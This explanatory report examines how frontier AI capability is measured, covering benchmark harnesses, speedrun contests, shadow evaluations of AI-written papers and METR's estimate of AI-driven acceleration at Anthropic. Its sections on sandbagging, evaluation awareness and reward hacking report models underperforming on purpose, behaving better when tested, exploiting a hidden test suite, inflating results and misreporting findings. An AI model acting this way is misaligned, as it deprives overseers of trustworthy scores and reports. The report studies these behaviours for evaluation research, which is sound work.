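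OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, called the result "real and useful", according to Mint Research. ARC Prize had kept the harness simple so that every model would face the same conditions. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, wrote on X that general-purpose settings are fair if every API user can use them and testers report the settings and cost, according to The Decoder.

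ARC Prize later tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness on games it does not publish in full. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
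| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, testing only at low effort would have missed 45 percentage points of performance, an example of weak elicitation. With OpenAI's memory features, the effort setting hardly mattered. More effort did not always help, so testers need to try several settings. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, because the standard one lets readers compare models under equal conditions and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own features.

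Test scores also understate ability when budgets are small. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows that Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 after 8.7 days. On Prime Intellect's scale, that closed about 41% and then 82% of the gap to the human record. Budgets can change rankings too. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours, but Opus 4.8 finished with the better result despite running for about half as long. Testers can plot scores against budget and keep running the test until the scores level off, though that gets expensive, as does raising token budgets in tests on simulated networks.

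### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Safeguards lower a score when they block a test task. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request sent through the API, the model refused to answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could count the refusal as a failure or send the task to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

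Suppose the safeguards block 15 of 100 tasks and Fable 5 passes 80 of the other 85. Its score is 80% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 94% if the tester leaves out the blocked tasks. If Opus 4.8 attempts the blocked tasks as a fallback and passes nine, the combined score is 89%. The 80% figure describes what a customer gets without the fallback. The 94% figure doesn't measure Fable 5's ability on the blocked tasks, which may be the most dangerous ones.

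The remedy is to test a version without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of Claude Mythos Preview in some of its risk tests, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Most outside testers have no access to these versions. Safeguards can also change between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes a change to the safeguards on frontier language-model development two days after the card's original date.

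A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It might do this if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the model and found none. That is reassuring about one model, but a model that sandbagged well would be hard to catch. Testers look for signs in a model's written reasoning and internal activity. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and it praised OpenAI for not training against that reasoning. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

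### Evaluation awareness

Sandbagging requires a model to recognise that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability might also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in transcripts of automated audits, which mainly test a model's conduct. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice.

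Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they give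 a reason to doubt that a low cheating rate in a test will carry over to ordinary work.

That doubt applies to the latest results on reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety firm Gray Swan measured reward hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra may cheat less, or it may be better at recognising the tests. METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in bad behaviour could make it more concerned, because models might have learned to evade detection.

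There is no standard way to correct a test score for evaluation awareness, which is a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers altered this awareness, and the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied from model to model. Awareness can therefore make a capability score too low if the model holds back, or more accurate if the model stops cheating.

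Testers can make tests more realistic, or run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and report the difference. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes limiting safety claims to the conditions the evidence covers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

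### Successes and failures

A clean success proves that a system has an ability under the conditions of the test, but a failure proves only that the system did not show it in that attempt. For example, in one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once its harness kept its reasoning. In the CIFAR study, Opus 4.8 listed training on smaller images as a possible improvement but never tried it, because it incorrectly treated the technique as already part of the known solution.

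Repeating a test makes failure more informative, but only about the same set-up. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the result is still compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Failing all of a hundred attempts lowers that limit to about 3%, but only for the harness used in the test. If that harness discards the model's reasoning, the failures are weak evidence of how the model would do in a better one.

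Reward hacking can make a score higher than the real capability. Fable 5 recorded a 22.0% improvement when speeding up training, but only a 7.6% improvement survived the experimenters' checks, so only the smaller figure is evidence of its skill. Before a passed test is treated as evidence of capability, someone has to rule out cheating and memorised answers, and preferably repeat the result. METR found that some apparently successful runs on long tasks had involved cheating, so even the most impressive results need these checks.

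A model that cheats to pass a test can still demonstrate a different ability. GPT-5.6 Sol used exploits to reveal a hidden test suite, which showed some skill at finding and using security flaws but not that it could do the assigned software task. Some agents have also attacked systems outside their tests. Success without cheating has limits too, since breaking into a network without defenders does not show that an agent could break into a defended one.

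## How well do AI systems do AI research when outsiders set and grade the work?

Most outside tests of AI research ability use verifiable tasks, and agents now do well on many of these. Agents have done much worse in the few tests where experts graded their answers to open research questions.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on a machine with eight H100 chips. The starting model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

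Quality here means *validation loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it has not trained on. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions in the text, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

The target is a loss of 3.28, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of *e*^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

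People who beat the record publish their code, so anyone can rerun it and see what they changed. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. The work resembles part of what AI companies do, since contributors redesign the model, write faster code for the chips and improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. AI companies later used one contributor's optimiser, Muon, to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

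This history lets testers compare an agent's progress with human effort. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggest that each further 1% cut in the record takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. An agent that cuts the record by 3% has therefore done roughly 48 hours of skilled human work.

Agents tend to make progress cheaply at first and then stall, while people keep finding improvements at a fairly steady cost. At some budget the two achieve the same improvement, and above it people achieve more for the same money. Judging by six expensive agent runs that started from the 86-second record, this budget is $3,000 or less, which buys an improvement of little more than 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but only about 70% of their changes seemed good enough for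 the contest's maintainer to accept.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. According to the list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), they cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, similar to many of the human records around them. One of these agents also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

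Recent progress has been far less regular. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger percentage cut than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. The new program uses the machine's ordinary processors, which are mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow which phrases in the training text. It gives the model the most common continuations as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them. At 16 hours of work for each 1%, this change would equal about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. The conversion into human hours works only for small improvements, and an agent that can find many of those might still never think of a change like Brunborg's.

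### Agents against the human record

Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change little besides the optimiser, its schedules and the model's starting values. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks in May, using the company's idle chips. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930, an improvement of 2%.

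People soon moved ahead again. Prime Intellect later made 153 autonomous runs with 18 models. Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 reached 2,920 steps and closed 54%. Those percentages imply a human record of about 2,600 steps. Some of the people who set it may have had AI help, so the comparison is between agents working alone and people who could use any tools.

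METR tests models before release on a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on it, and METR gave this as a main reason for judging the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR also relied on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and a researcher interview, so the judgement is only partly based on an outside test.

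On 23 September, METR recorded this judgement and its view that full automation was unlikely. It had not yet finished its October audit at Anthropic, which gave it much more internal information.

In June, METR found that Mythos 5 could solve some hard software tasks that had been too difficult for every public model it had previously tested. But the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. When METR (2026) later tested Mythos 5.1, it used both the speedrun and Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. METR's assessment still rested mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

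### Shadow evaluations

An open-ended task needs a judge, and the obvious candidates are the reviewers who select papers for scientific conferences. In 2025, reviewers for a workshop assessed three papers written by AI Scientist-v2, a system made by the company Sakana, and scored one above the acceptance threshold.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such acceptances are weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

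Kirgis and colleagues devised the *shadow evaluation* as an alternative. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorised the findings and cannot look them up, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about the characters that language models adopt, how these are structured and how far people can control them. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and the task was to design a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the old. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the agent's questions, without hinting at promising approaches.

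Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, up to $500 more to rent chips, and free use of the web. It could delegate work to subagents, including one that reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The experimenters intervened three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

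The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Yet the agents had done all the engineering the research required. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with code to reproduce every result. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing folder and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle the agents could not get past. This surprised the project's collaborators. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

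Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. They also found a few minor results interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

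### Why the authors rejected the papers

The agents went wrong mainly in choosing what to try and interpreting their results. The Personas agent planned to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The experimenters had tried to prevent this by barring it from writing during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, but the subagent approved its first request.

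The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, found its choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. Such tests often miss real effects. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops an idea after one failure will discard 70% of its good ideas. Because the agents tried their best ideas first, they also dropped those first. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither changed direction fundamentally after that.

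None of the agents' reviews of their own papers recommended acceptance, and these reviews contained many of the criticisms that human graders later made. But the reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even when fixing a fault required better data or a different approach. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this recommendation too much weight in their final reports.

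More money would probably not have helped, since the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets. They also finished early, even though their own reviews still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and the conference could have rejected them without review for that alone.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five. A research paper has no timer to manipulate, as the CIFAR speedrun did, but an agent could still have tried to mislead its reviewers.

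### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 78% of the time would still fail two independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same problems in two trial runs on the same questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off, and when they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. These results make a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but they do not show how agents would do on other questions.

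The graders also had a stake in the outcome, since they are co-authors of the evaluation. They knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach and marked down sound papers that took a different one.

Bias is less likely to explain the specific faults they found. Anyone can count the pages, and a reader with no stake can see that a few failed signals do not rule out all the others. The agents' own reviewer made the same objection. Bias might tip a borderline paper into rejection, but marks of 1 and 2 out of 6 were well below the borderline. Independent experts could resolve more of the doubt by grading the human and AI papers without knowing which was which.

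A bigger gap in the design is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The original researchers had months, and a good researcher might also have failed to produce a publishable paper in a week. The experiment therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but it doesn't show whether a person would have done better in the same time. Still, a person short of time would be unlikely to stop exploring after five hours and leave more than half the budget unspent.

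The collaborators had thought rejection more likely, giving the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. They might give newer models better odds, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment on more papers with models including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tried a task that needs a new idea but still produces a numerical score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It compared their improvement with the human method's:

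$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{model's improvement}}{\text{human method's improvement}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%, even though the experiments cost thousands of dollars. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.2. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

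Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores may reflect memory as much as inventiveness. Their failure to match it is more informative, because it shows that knowing of the method was not enough to get its full benefit.

This kind of test stops being useful once researchers publish the method, so testers would need a new method for each generation of models, preferably an unpublished one. Shadow evaluations have the same requirement, and one of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is already public.

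The invention test also suggests that agents don't always do well when a computer can score the result. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record on Prime Intellect's speedrun but achieved only 2% of the human gain on the invention test. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% of the gap on the speedrun but did better than Fable 5 on the invention test. Agents on the speedrun can make thousands of attempts and combine many small improvements. A new training method may require an idea that small improvements don't lead to, like those in Brunborg's hints. The invention test had only one method to match, so the difference between the two models could be partly luck.

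### Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested models on its staff's work. In an early attempt, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this into a collection of regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather the background they need and use the right tools, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

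Hong and colleagues point out that makers of ordinary benchmarks often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model matches a person. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch's tasks, each averaging 65%.

The following month, Hong reported on six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. The newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. An employer would not have expected that gap from Epoch's index of benchmark scores, where the two are nearly level.

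A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because marks for the easier parts do not make up for a serious mistake. A report with correct calculations and tidy charts might earn most of the marks and still be unusable if it missed the main finding. Models struggled to pick out key findings in Epoch's research tasks. They also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

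These results come from a single employer, whose staff set and marked the tasks. If Epoch used the same tasks and marking in both months, the leading Claude model's average rose by 17 points with one new release, so the finding that no model meets the employee standard may soon be out of date.

### What the gap between tasks supports

The tests differ in much more than whether a computer can score the result:

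| Test | Who set the task | Who graded it | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser speedrun (Prime Intellect) | Public contest | Automatic count of training steps | 153 runs, 18 models | Best model closed 82% of the gap to the human record |
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun (METR) | METR, adapting the contest | Automatic score, interpreted by METR | Mythos 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 | Strong performance, supporting "a substantial step" up |
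| Shadow evaluation (Kirgis and colleagues) | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | Two papers, one main run each | Both rejected |
| Invention test (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI | Gain compared with the human method's | One method, two models that had not seen it | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Real work (Hong) | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, by hand | Six models | None met the employee standard |

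Together, these studies support the claim that agents can do days of research engineering without help and can improve a well-defined score, but they give much less support to the claim that agents can run a research project. METR, Kirgis and colleagues, and Epoch all saw models misjudge which information or findings mattered most. Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch also saw agents settle too readily on an early approach. The three groups used different tasks and mostly different models, so one set of biased graders could not account for the pattern.

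The size of the gap is much less certain, because nobody gave the same model equally difficult tasks of both kinds with the same budget. The standards also differ. An agent can improve a training program in a way that a developer could use immediately and still be a long way from writing a paper that a leading conference would accept.

Agents' weakness in open-ended research matters less if most of the work at leading AI companies consists of improving well-specified scores. In that case, agents could speed up AI development considerably before they can write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the companies' work is of this kind and how much is open-ended.

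Agents might also improve quickly at open-ended research if developers could score it automatically and use the scores as a reward in training. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation could possibly provide such scores, because they consistently rejected the two papers that human experts also rejected. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected anything. Testing this would require giving the reviewers good papers as well.

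## Is AI speeding up research inside the companies that build it?

A company that can set agents to work day and night on well-specified problems ought to improve its models faster than it used to. The test scores of successive models give some idea of whether it has, but it is much harder to work out how much of any speedup is due to AI.

When a company's progress doubles in a year, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the company will usually have changed other things too. It may have bought more chips or hired more researchers. It may also have trained its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which can raise scores more than general ability. METR randomly assigned when programmers could use AI in its trials, so it could isolate AI's effect. No leading company is likely to give up AI for a year to provide a comparison, so investigators compare the company with its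 own past, when its staff, chips and methods were also different.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to answer this question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

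They also saw employee survey results (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic shared metrics from each stage of training and its forecasts for a future model. METR did not use the unreleased models itself and, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), did not ask to.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The main evidence METR could publish is a change in the slope of a capability index.

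### How to estimate a change of slope

The index is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Epoch's method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and looks for the values that best reproduce the actual scores:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

Here *k* sets how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This method puts old and new models on one scale even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

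The next step is to plot each model's capability against its date. METR used the day on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include models that Anthropic never released. In its simplest form, the trend is two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint *T*:

$$C(t)=\begin{cases} a+b_1t & \text{if } t\le T\\ a+b_1T+b_2(t-T) & \text{if } t>T\end{cases}$$

The acceleration is the new slope divided by the old, *b*₂/*b*₁. METR estimated it at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic's models had therefore gained roughly as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate.

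The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or scale. The scale matters a great deal because benchmark scores show that one model is more capable than another, but not whether 10 points near the top of the index represent as much progress as 10 points near the bottom. If a point near the top represented only 60% as much progress, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 would really be about 1.1.

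METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot show which is right.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It offered two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so a scale based partly on competitors' scores may measure Anthropic's own progress poorly. Both are plausible, and the published evidence is not enough to choose between them.

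Analysts must also choose the shape of the trend. When Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it compared a straight line, lines with breaks and several smooth curves. For the lines with breaks, it used a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises each extra breakpoint. Without such a penalty, an analyst can always improve the fit by adding another breakpoint.

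The data from Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

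But there could have been a jump as well as a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

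METR gave further reasons its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated and consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Agents did far better on such tasks than in open-ended research.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

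METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other causes were harder to rule out. Anthropic staff had no consensus. One researcher said AI let people test far more ideas, because coding one up used to take a day or two and some experiments never got done. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

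METR judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. It thought that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps about 80%, but called this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

A simple calculation shows what that guess would mean. If progress is *r* times as fast as before and AI causes a share *s* of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the rate to

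$$1+s(r-1)$$

times the old trend. With *r* at 1.9, the increase is 0.9. Taking 80% of that gives 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The other 0.18 would come from everything else.

| AI's share of the increase | Progress 1.4 times as fast | Progress 1.9 times as fast | Progress 2.8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.45 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
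| 100% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The value of *r* depends on measured benchmark scores and on the assumptions about scale. The share *s* is METR's judgement, based on internal records and conversations with researchers rather than a comparison of work with and without AI. The figure of 1.7 is therefore only as reliable as that judgement, even though it looks like a measurement.

The share of the speedup due to AI may not have a single correct value, because causes can multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI alone would make research 1.5 times as fast, hiring alone would make it 1.3 times as fast, and the two together make it 1.95 times as fast. Taking away AI would remove 68% of the increase, and taking away hiring would remove 47%, which adds up to more than 100%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the company and still attribute different shares of the increase to AI.

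In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection, based on OpenAI's history. OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models did not show a similar acceleration until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

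This would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It also challenges METR's view of what happened next, because OpenAI's progress stayed on a steeper trend after 2024 without much help from agents. A lasting increase in the rate of progress is therefore not by itself evidence that AI caused it. METR may have had good reasons to favor AI as the explanation for 2026, but they are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

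Other measures of AI's contribution are weaker. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless concludes from the code figures that AI has more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). He assumes that the code is as good as before and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with him.

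In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Like Redwood Research's formula, her calculation allows for computing power, which faster researchers do not increase. She estimates that researchers would have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

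She notes that ten is close to the 12 that staff reported. This is not strong support, because the staff figure comes from emoji votes and hers comes from a rough model that starts by assuming AI has doubled progress.

For now, METR mostly describes AI helping people. It found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

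### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

A doubling matters because Anthropic uses it as a safety threshold. As Cotra describes the policy in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

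In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

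METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought that describing this as about two would have informed readers better. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure here. Anthropic's public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was clearly below its threshold.

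In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. METR also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. A twofold acceleration in research that people still direct is a reason to prepare, but it is much less dangerous than research that AI carries out alone.

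Anthropic had earlier reached a similar conclusion with weaker support. Its Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The evidence included a small staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

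By November the disagreement was about whether Anthropic had met the threshold itself. In the filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks that it already has. A few days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the corresponding threshold crossed, which the company calls Autonomy Threat Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls this gaslighting, given METR's estimate of 1.9 and its view that the figure might be as high as 3. He also complains that such decisions come down to "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement call.

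METR's numbers do not prove him right. The central estimate from the index is below two, and the estimate that includes all developers' models is well below two. METR measured well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall progress. The baselines may also differ. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

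However, the policy applies if Anthropic expects a doubling and AI is a plausible cause, without requiring proof. METR's best overall estimate was already about a twofold speedup, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Given that evidence, Anthropic would have to explain why it did not expect a doubling soon, and its own filing suggests that it did expect one. Mowshowitz's case is therefore stronger as a complaint about how Anthropic applied its policy than as a claim that research had certainly doubled in speed.

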